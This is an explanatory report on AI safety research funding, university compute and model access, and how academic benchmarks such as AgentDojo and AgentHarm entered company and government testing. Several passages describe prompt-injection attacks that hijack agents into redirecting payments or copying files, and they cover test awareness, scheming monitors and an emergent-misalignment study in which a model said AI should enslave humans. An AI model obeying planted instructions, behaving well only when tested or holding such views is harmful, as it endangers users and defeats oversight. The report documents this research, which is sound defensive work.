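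The share of the money is harder to determine and may be smaller. The four Canadian university grants total about £360,000 for the first year, just over 1% of the fund, and each is worth about a fifth of the average award. Canada also seems to have paid for them itself. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported the federal pledge of C$1 million to the fund, and CIFAR later announced its own C$1 million commitment together with the four Canadian winners. The researchers gained access to the fund's computing and advisers, but membership brought little foreign money into Canadian universities.

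The British government will pay five researchers in Tübingen to work full time for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). They are studying test awareness, a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass its safety evaluations but may still misbehave with real users. The group plans to publish its benchmarks and its methods for detecting and reducing test awareness so that developers and safety institutes can use them for free.

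### One large bet on LawZero

All of these grants are far smaller than LawZero's funding. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, launched LawZero in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, and many of its researchers have ties there, but it is not a university laboratory.

On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Yoon's (2026) *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*. The total is a maximum, and the governments may pay less. Until then LawZero had relied on donations, which The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put at more than US$35 million.

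LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, meant to monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own, because a monitor without goals should have no motive to deceive the people relying on it. It is not yet known whether such a system can also be capable enough to supervise a frontier model, and finding out is expensive.

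The best argument for concentrating the money is the cost of building and training an alternative kind of advanced AI, which no collection of C$100,000 grants would let anyone do. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero plans to spend part of the money on dedicated computing in Canada and an office in Berlin. A single organisation can also keep a team of engineers together for years, which a professor with one-year grants cannot do. And if only frontier developers can try expensive safety ideas, nobody else will test the ones those companies find commercially unattractive.

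Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued in The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that safety research has to keep pace with AI's capabilities and that Canada needs its own infrastructure to support it.

The argument for spreading the money is that nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, and LawZero pursues one family of ideas under one scientific founder. Canada's C$150 million would fund the CIFAR programme at its average yearly rate for over 24 years, or pay for 1,500 of the programme's C$100,000 grants. Many small teams are also more likely to find faults in each other's work. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, similarly defended the Alignment Project by saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". University grants also pay to train people who can later work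 anywhere, including at LawZero.

Concentration has another drawback in a small country. Bengio founded both Mila and LawZero, holds one of CIFAR's C$100,000 grants, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which gave LawZero a grant. There is no sign of impropriety, and the UK institute says outside reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals. But a young Canadian researcher who thinks Scientist AI is a mistake has few large funders to turn to that are not already invested in it.

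Each argument is right about a different kind of research. Building a new system takes concentrated money, while finding flaws in existing systems can be cheap and benefits from many independent attempts. The weakness in Canada's record is the lack of mid-sized grants. CIFAR's largest award is C$700,000 over two years, and the next larger commitment is C$150 million to LawZero. Five grants of C$5 million each, spread over five years, would cost a sixth of that and let several university groups hire engineers and pursue their own ideas.

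LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure. This funding commitment makes two governments by far its largest known backers, so its protection from government pressure now depends heavily on the funding's terms.

### Other governments and donors

Canada's figures can't represent the European Union, Switzerland, Singapore, South Korea, Japan or India, which have their own ways of funding research. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* gives that institute a budget of A$29.9 million for research, engineering and policy work inside government. Comparing this with CIFAR's similar figure of C$27 million could mislead, because the CIFAR money is for a programme of outside research. The closer equivalent is the C$50 million for the whole Canadian institute.

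Private donors were funding university safety research in these countries well before most of the government programmes existed. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended US$16.6 million for alignment projects on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists recipients at the University of Toronto, Concordia University in Montreal and the Technion in Israel, alongside Princeton and Stanford. Much of the money went to American recipients, but the total, about C$21 million at the time, was over three-quarters of what the Canadian government later promised CIFAR for a period of more than four years.

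Companies also give money through the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers, lists awards from the fund in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grantees include the California Institute of Technology and Morgan State University in the United States, and non-university groups such as Apollo Research in London, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users.

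### Does the money steer the research?

Every funder here influences research to some extent by choosing what to pay for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to two problems: stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Governments also prioritise other problems. When CIFAR's programme began, its directors said it would concentrate on current and emerging risks before any longer-term threat to human survival, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

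The Canadian grants allow a rough comparison between funders. CIFAR's own competitions funded projects on misinformation, court evidence, dialects and political persuasion, along with some on controlling AI models. The Alignment Project's four Canadian grants all went to alignment or the theory behind it. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto won grants from both. Her Alignment Project grant is for mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of groups of AI agents. Her CIFAR project, shared with a colleague and announced five weeks later, is about teaching language models to understand social norms and institutions. The two calls for proposals probably explain some of the difference.

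Still, a funder may be finding people who already wanted to do the work. Jonas Geiping, one of the three group leaders on the Tübingen grant, joined the institute in 2023 and leads a team on safety and efficiency. Maksym Andriushchenko had set up a safety and alignment group there several months before the institute announced the grant. With the British money, they could probably do more of the work they were already doing.

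Company funding raises a more specific worry, that a university that depends on OpenAI's money might avoid questions that embarrass OpenAI. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reported that OpenAI has said its contribution will not influence the choice of projects. The UK institute, not OpenAI, runs the selection. OpenAI's assurance is limited evidence because it concerns the company's own influence. The fund's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies as a member of OpenAI's board.

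The Tübingen grant is some evidence against the worry. If models can tell when they are being tested, the safety results that companies publish become less reassuring, yet a fund with four AI and cloud companies among its backers is paying for research on this problem. But companies have their own reasons to want the problem solved, so the grant is a fairly easy test. Funding a project on whether a particular developer keeps its safety promises would be a harder one.

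Companies seem more likely to influence a fund's agenda than to interfere with individual grants. A company can back a fund whose priorities already suit it, without needing to influence which projects are selected. Glaese said that the Alignment Project "complements our internal alignment work". That is a sensible reason for OpenAI to fund it, and also a reason to expect fewer grants for subjects that companies neglect, such as misinformation and medical uses.

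A good way to measure the fund's influence is to compare the winners with the 41 shortlisted teams it did not fund, most of which were presumably nearly as good. If the unfunded teams carry on with the projects they proposed, the money mainly speeds up work that universities had already chosen. If they switch to other subjects while the winners stay, funders are deciding what gets studied.

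## What surveys show about computing power and model access

Grants like these mostly pay for people. A researcher who studies a language model also needs GPUs to run it on, and often needs more access to it than ordinary customers get. University researchers generally report having few GPUs. It is less clear how much this shortage holds them back, because two surveys seem to contradict each other.

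### Two surveys that seem to disagree

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the more pessimistic survey. In April 2024, the team asked academics how much computing power they could use for a single project. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The sample is small, and because the team recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, it may include too many people with a grievance.

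The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at three out of five or lower. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for a turn.

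Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, reported more encouraging results from AI researchers in the United States. Their mid-2022 survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a contact list of about 31,000 people. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge or talent as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and about a fifth said they would buy compute first.

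The team works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In its summary of the survey, CSET warns policymakers against treating compute as "an all-purpose lever" for AI progress.

Both surveys can be right, because researchers choose projects that fit their machines. One respondent told the Georgetown team, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A professor with four GPUs may never consider training a large model, and so never reject that project for lack of GPUs. In the same survey, 43% said they had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised projects for that reason in the previous two years. The shortage seems to lead researchers to scale projects down more often than to abandon them.

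The people who used the most compute were also the most worried about running short, and the heaviest users in universities were the most worried of all. Gelles and colleagues conclude that if a government offers compute to every researcher, those who already use a lot will be the quickest to take it, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

Academics and industry researchers in the Georgetown survey reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, but this doesn't show that they used similar amounts of computing power, because an hour on a gaming card counts the same as an hour on a data-centre chip. By Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, the A100, a data-centre GPU that many academics use, does more than four times as many operations per second as the RTX 3090, a popular desktop card. The Georgetown sample also covers AI research of every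 kind, including robotics and computer vision, and predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence about what it takes to study a frontier model in 2026.

### What four GPUs are good for

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it takes to train models on university hardware. Their main example is Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters, which its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Repeating this on four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with default settings. By testing combinations of known efficiency methods, such as splitting the model's data across GPUs to save memory, the team cut this to 18 days. That amounts to 72 GPU-days, compared with the original 192, which a well-equipped laboratory could manage.

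Even the largest model tested is very small, with 6.9 billion parameters. Training it takes about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or 32 days on eight H100s, the best machine in the study. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶ operations, about 7,700 times higher, and the same machine would need about 670 years to reach it.

Most research on large models doesn't involve training one from scratch. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses. Initial large-scale training was the subject of 13% of the papers, while nearly half dealt with running finished models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the same number the typical academic had in April 2024. A few enormous projects raised the mean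 to 46.

Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations. The correlation was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for their combined processing speed. Rich institutions also have famous professors and good connections, so this doesn't prove that more computing power leads to better papers. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers involved somewhat less compute on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers looked very similar.

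These figures probably understate how much computing power the research required. Only about a sixth of the papers stated how many GPUs were used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. In the 140 cases where they could compare the published number with the author's answer, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% reported using fewer. Some of the difference may come from experiments left out of the final paper. Projects that failed for lack of GPUs would not appear in the data.

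Newer figures are scarce. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, an essay by Allen and Taufer published on 13 November 2026, still relies on the April 2024 survey to describe the resources academics have. That survey is old for this field, and models have grown a great deal since.

The United States runs national computing resources that researchers at any university can apply to use. According to the essay, people at the country's top research universities made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The Georgetown team feared much the same concentration, and it could also happen in the smaller countries now building national machines.

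### Where the computing power is

Access to computing power varies widely between countries, but the differences don't track whether a country has frontier developers. A respondent in Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging". A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer and no cluster. A Swiss respondent was expecting a new national machine. The team checked and found that it was planned to have 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities, ten times the number the respondent had given.

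Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, with its 10,000 GPUs, is a good measure of what a small rich country can offer. A laboratory that got 1% of them for a month would have 100 GPUs, 25 times what the typical academic had. That is plenty for most safety experiments on existing models. Training a frontier model with 10²⁶ operations would take the whole machine away from other Swiss scientists for a little over a year, assuming the GPUs ran at a respectable 40% of their top speed.

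Japan has a machine of similar rank, ABCI 3.0. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that it opened to the public in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Singapore has committed S$270 million to its National Supercomputing Centre and related training. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that a machine's size doesn't show who may use it or whether it suits AI work. Researchers elsewhere can also apply for time on shared machines through the EuroHPC programme in Europe and national schemes in Canada and India. For a safety laboratory, the size of its allocation and the wait for it matter more than the size of the machine.

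In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million in compute to safety research in Britain. At the 2024 price of $250,000 for a machine with eight H100s, that would buy 8,000 GPUs, close to the Swiss total. The actual number depends on how Nvidia values its hardware, and the benefit to universities depends on their share. Like some of the Canadian money, this is a pledge, but it would far exceed anything Canada has offered its university safety researchers.

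Commercial data centres are the other possible source of GPUs. In a 2024 census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues located the largest cloud companies' GPUs and sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. The census assigned data centres to countries by location, so an American company's data centre in Sweden counts as Swedish.

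*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these represent 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment is 56%. Companies from the host country account for only 11% of the total investment.

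Those percentages are rough because the team could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects and used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, since few projects disclose how many GPUs they have. Still, Richardson and colleagues make a strong case that a country may not control the data centres on its own soil, because the United States and China can both make legal claims on what their companies run abroad. Public supercomputers are less exposed to such claims. Nearly all the supercomputers in the dataset belong to governments or public-private partnerships, so they are probably a safer and cheaper source of computing power for universities.

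Few academics had a cloud budget, and the price of renting helps explain why. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, while reserving a comparable one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

### A grant compared with one OpenAI researcher

Researchers also differ in how much AI they can use in their work, a newer inequality that GPU counts don't measure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

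Each of the C$165,000 safety grants that Canadian professors won in February 2026 is worth about US$120,000. If a professor spent the whole grant on AI at the OpenAI rate, it would last 50 working days and leave nothing to pay anyone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day. At that rate, the grant would last just over one working week. Canada's agreement with CIFAR, averaged over its term, would cover the AI spending of about seven median OpenAI researchers.

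The comparison is unfair in several ways. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs are presumably well below list prices. The Canadian grants also include some computing resources. Finally, spending doesn't measure how much research gets done. Udinmwen reports that, according to OpenAI, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting several hours without human help and failed at about three-quarters of the harder coding tasks.

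The median is also changing very fast. Fortune (2026) reported that it was just over $600 a day in mid-August, so it quadrupled in about three months. The same calculation using August's median would have given $150,000 a year, only a quarter more than the grant. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds an even steeper recent trend. A yearly total based on November's rate could be far too low by next spring, or too high if the company decides that much of this use is wasteful.

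In 2022, researchers in the Georgetown survey wanted to hire people more than they wanted to buy compute. These were separate purchases then, but AI agents that run on compute can now do part of a research assistant's job, such as writing code and monitoring experiments overnight. A laboratory short of programmers can buy some of that labour by the hour if it has the money. The survey's finding that talent matters more than compute may therefore no longer mean that money for compute is a low priority.

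Companies can narrow this gap cheaply. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. That should help a group in Montreal or Tübingen write code and read papers faster, but it helps much less with studying the models themselves.

### Levels of model access

Model access means what an outside researcher may do with a model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divide it into five categories: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having information about how the developer made it. They interviewed 12 researchers and reviewed 66 safety papers to see which kinds of access each paper used. The table follows their scheme but splits or merges a few categories and adds a sample question for each level.

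| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts in bulk and read the answers | How often does an agent obey instructions hidden in a web page? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | How close did the model come to a harmful answer it didn't give? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Can a little extra training undo the safeguards? |
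| Reading activations | See the numbers the model computes for a given input | Does the model register that someone is testing it? |
| Changing activations | Switch off or replace parts of that computation | Does it behave differently without that signal? |
| Weights | Download the model and do all of the above | Which inputs would an attacker with a full copy find? |
| Training records | Examine the data, methods and earlier versions | Did a bad habit come from the data or arise by itself? |

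Researchers can do a lot of useful work with queries alone. Most evaluations measure only a model's behaviour, and a third of the evaluation papers in the study relied entirely on a developer's programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's own software send prompts and collect the answers. A chat window requires a person to type the prompts, so free ChatGPT accounts for academics may not provide even the lowest level of access in the table.

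Queries also cost money, and precise statistics require many of them. If an agent fails in 1% of trials, a lab needs about 9,500 trials to estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. At a dollar per trial, testing ten models costs $95,000, which is most of a C$165,000 grant. A PhD student complained to Bucknall and Trager that experiments through an API get expensive when the results have to be statistically significant.

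Seeing the output probabilities can save some of that expense. A model picks each word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. If the first word of a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a researcher who can see the probabilities can detect it with a single query, while one who can only read answers may need tens of thousands of queries to see it once. Robustness researchers in the study made particular use of output probabilities.

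Fine-tuning lets researchers study how a model could change with further training. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers used it, which is unsurprising because many alignment methods are themselves forms of extra training. One interviewee wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which would be impossible without a practical way to fine-tune a suitable model. A company can offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the model, but researchers then often don't know exactly what the company's software is doing.

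Access to a model's internals lets researchers investigate what causes its behaviour. Test awareness, the subject of the British grant to Tübingen, is one example. A researcher who can only query a model can compare its behaviour on prompts that look like tests with its behaviour on prompts that look like real use. If it behaves better on the tests, it may have recognised them as tests, but the two sets of prompts will also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

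With access to activations, the researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether the prompt is a test. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To check, the researcher can suppress the signal and run the tests again. If the good behaviour disappears, the model was probably behaving well because it had recognised a test. Querying alone could not establish this as firmly, but suppressing the signal requires permission to change activations as well as read them.

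None of the 25 interpretability papers, which try to explain how models work inside, relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, nine studied downloadable models and two used a mixture.

Training records are the easiest level of access to overlook. An interviewee who studies how training in one area changes behaviour in others explained that, without the training data, researchers cannot tell whether a model has really generalised a worrying behaviour or just copied it. Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who had attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. After publication, credible sources told him that the developer had not used that method on the model, so his explanation no longer held.

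Of 37 papers from companies, 26 studied models that the company had built. Only one of the 18 university papers was based on that kind of access. Ten used downloadable models, five used an API and two used both. The sample leans towards companies because the search began with papers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller safety organisations, then added papers that cited them. This makes it a poor guide to how much safety research universities do, though it still gives a decent picture of their methods.

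Seven of the interviewees, all at universities, said that model availability often decides which projects they take on. One laboratory had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". The Georgetown survey found that researchers adapted to limited access to GPUs in the same way. Both adaptations are hard to see from outside because researchers do not report which experiments they decided not to propose.

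Companies have good reasons to restrict access to their models. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, and an attacker could use them to remove the safeguards. But companies could give researchers more than a chat window without releasing the weights. For example, a company could run a researcher's probe on its own servers and return only the result, without revealing the model's activations. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build dedicated research APIs for people they trust, offering output probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about training, and families of related models for comparison. They also ask developers to keep old versions available so that researchers can repeat earlier experiments.

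A researcher's country generally matters less than whether they work at a frontier AI company. The study doesn't separate American academics from foreign ones, and a professor at Stanford who can only query a closed model faces the same obstacle as one in Zurich. Some governments, however, have negotiated deeper access for their own institutes.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Anyone can download, inspect and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. This gives a university every level of access in the table except the training records, without requiring a company's approval for each experiment. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most, probably for these reasons. It is harder to say how much a result on Llama reveals about Claude or GPT.

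In 2023 the main objection to using open models was that they were too weak. Seven of the 12 people whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model that certain words now stand for *x* and *y*, then continuing the conversation with those letters. GPT-4 did this easily, while the large open models available then struggled. It makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind an ability in a model that barely has it. Another interviewee said that the best downloadable models were "maybe borderline viable" for such work.

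That objection is much weaker now. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that are only a few months behind the American leaders, so researchers can download a model that does nearly everything the closed models could do earlier in the year. Unless a behaviour is very new, some open model probably has it.

The problem now is that the best open models are too large for a university's machines. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which take up two terabytes at the usual two bytes each. Storing them in memory requires 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or seven if the parameters are compressed to a quarter of that size. In 2024 the typical academic had four GPUs, and 41% of the respondents in that survey could not link several machines into one.

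A laboratory can instead pay a cloud company to run the model and send it queries, but it then loses the access to internals that made an open model attractive. Many groups will study a smaller open model, so some of the 2023 objection applies again. For this kind of research, compute and model access are one problem. A national machine like the Swiss one is more useful to a safety laboratory than its size suggests, because it lets researchers study the internals of large models that others can only query.

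Few developers release their training data along with their model weights. The models released with both, such as Pythia, are mostly small and built for research, so the best-documented models tend to be the least like frontier models.

How well a result transfers from open to closed models depends a lot on the kind of result, and methods transfer best. If a group in Singapore finds an attack by studying the internals of an open model, it can try the same text on closed models through their APIs within a day. Checking the attack requires only queries, so a small laboratory can produce a finding about a frontier model without seeing its internals.

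If 30% of attacks succeed against an open model, that is very weak evidence about the rate for a closed one, which had different safety training and usually runs behind filters that block some requests before they reach the model. A laboratory that wants a rate for a closed product has to test that product. Negative results are even weaker evidence, because a closed model with different training might try to deceive its testers even if no open model does.

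Findings about internal mechanisms are the hardest to check on closed models. Suppose the test-awareness experiment works on an open model, and the researchers can show which signal the model relies on and what happens when they remove it. They may reasonably suspect that closed models of similar design have a similar signal. They can query those models for outward signs of it, but the decisive test requires access to the model's internal computation, which only the developer has or can grant.

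## Tests and findings traced from universities into company and government use

A university lab that can only query a closed model can still build a test that companies and governments run themselves. The best-documented case is AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark from ETH Zurich released in June 2024. Within about a year, the American and British governments, Meta and Google had all worked with it. None of them is on record as having held back a model because of it.

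### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often prompt injection lets an attacker hijack an AI agent. All six authors worked at ETH Zurich, and three also worked at Invariant Labs, a spin-off of the university. The Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse supported Edoardo Debenedetti, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded Jie Zhang.

The benchmark simulates four settings, filled with invented emails, bills and bookings, and gives the agent 74 software tools for working in them. In each setting there are ordinary tasks from a user and goals that an attacker might have. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting produces the 629 security cases:

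| Setting | What the agent handles | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send money to a different account. After the agent finishes, a short program checks which payments went out from the simulated bank. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge, as many benchmarks do, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

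The study scores usefulness and security separately. Usefulness is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured first with no attack and then under attack. Security depends on the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. A combined score would hide the difference between the two, since an agent that refuses to do anything is perfectly secure but useless. Weak models also look safer than they are. The more capable models in the study tended to be easier to hijack, probably because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out.

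The strongest version of the group's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, in 48% of cases overall and 92% in the Slack setting. A simple safeguard, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data, cut the overall rate to 7.5%. The safeguard is less effective when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, which was true in 17% of cases.

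The researchers needed only query access to the ten models they tested, but Anthropic's limits on the number of queries to Claude 3 Opus kept them from studying it in depth. They ran their detailed experiments on GPT-4o.

### The American and British institutes

The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began using the benchmark within months. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how its staff spent several days fixing bugs in the Swiss test cases and making the software work with Inspect, the British institute's testing program. They also added attacker goals that the original lacked, such as running an untrusted program on the user's computer and copying out all of the user's files. They then released the improved version for anyone to use.

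Their main experiment tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which was among the models most resistant to hijacking on AgentDojo. Working with specialists from the UK institute, they developed new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, which greatly understated Claude's vulnerability, since the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

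CAISI's use of AgentDojo is clearly recorded, but there is no record that it changed a decision, and CAISI doesn't report that Anthropic altered Claude as a result. CAISI's main lesson was that testers must adapt their attacks to each new system, which Debenedetti and colleagues had already given as their reason for making AgentDojo easy to extend. Still, an American agency with its own engineers chose to build on a Swiss test instead of writing one, which presumably saved it a good deal of work.

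The UK institute includes the benchmark in its public library of tests. According to the library's page, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the workspace setting now has 14 attacker goals, up from six, and the Slack setting has one fewer user task. These changes bring the number of pairings in the four original settings to 944. The library doesn't include the stronger attacks from the joint exercise, which the two institutes have kept private.

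The maintainers ran the test on two models in June 2025 and printed their results beside those from the benchmark's own leaderboard:

| Model | Whose run | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AgentDojo leaderboard | 88.7% | 77.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | British library | 83.3% | 71.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo leaderboard | 69.1% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
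| GPT-4o | British library | 68.8% | 49.4% | 31.4% |

The two runs give similar results for Claude. For GPT-4o, the attack rates differ by 16 points even though the model and type of attack are the same, and the stated margin of error is only 1.5 points. The British version handles the agent's tool calls differently and may use a different version of the tasks, and one of these probably explains the gap. A developer could therefore report whichever version made its model look better.

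If a test is in the library, somebody has adapted it and made it easy to run, but the institute may not have used it on an unreleased model.

### Meta and Google measure their defences

Meta's engineers used AgentDojo to test a free set of filters for AI agents, described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2025). One filter scans incoming text for planted instructions, and another reads the agent's reasoning to check that it is still working on the user's request. In Meta's tests, attacks succeeded in 17.6% of cases without the filters and 1.75% with both. The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%. Meta could report this drop because the Zurich group had designed AgentDojo to measure usefulness and security separately.

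Google used the benchmark in a joint project with ETH. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a defence called CaMeL, which assumes that a model will sometimes be fooled and limits the damage, whereas most defences try to stop the model from being fooled.

CaMeL splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted emails and web pages but has no tools, so it can't act on anything in them. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules. A rule might forbid sending a confidential file to an address that appeared in an incoming email. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

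In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison had already proposed separating the two models. Debenedetti and colleagues cited his proposal in the AgentDojo paper when they discussed where simpler safeguards fail.

CaMeL also comes closest to having changed a decision. In December 2025 Google's security team publicly explained how it protects the AI agent in the Chrome browser. One safeguard is a separate model that checks each planned action without seeing the web page's content. The team wrote that CaMeL had partly inspired this design, but described it as Google DeepMind research and did not mention ETH.

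### From image classifiers to agents

AgentDojo grew out of older European work on robustness. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen published AutoAttack, which tests image classifiers with four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Researchers who proposed a defence had often overestimated it because they tested it with weak or badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and, for all but one, measured lower robustness than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

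A year later, a group from Tübingen, EPFL in Switzerland, and two American universities used AutoAttack to build RobustBench, a public leaderboard covering more than 120 models. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tested their own classifiers with AutoAttack and appear on the leaderboard. But these classifiers were research models for small images and were far from being products.

The more lasting effect may have been on people. Debenedetti and Maksym Andriushchenko, both then at EPFL, co-authored RobustBench, and each later led a benchmark for AI agents. In the AgentDojo paper, Debenedetti and colleagues mention AutoAttack as the kind of strong automatic attack that prompt injection research still lacked. Robustness work on older systems carried over to language models in this case, though that is hard to show in general.

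Andriushchenko wrote the AgentHarm benchmark with co-authors from the UK institute, the security company Gray Swan and other organisations. Unlike AgentDojo, it covers users who ask an agent to do harm. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, or 440 tasks with variations. The scoring measures both whether the agent refuses and whether it completes the task, since an agent that agrees but fails does little damage. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the requests, while Mistral Large 2 refused about 1%.

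xAI reported results on both AgentHarm and AgentDojo in its model card for Grok 4 in August 2025. That is recorded use by a frontier developer. The UK institute's library also has AgentHarm, but this counts for less because the institute's own staff helped to write it.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a good reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that the model learned something about bad intentions as well as bad code.

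Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, led the project. The eight authors included Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology, Xuchan Bao of the University of Toronto, and others at University College London and the UK institute.

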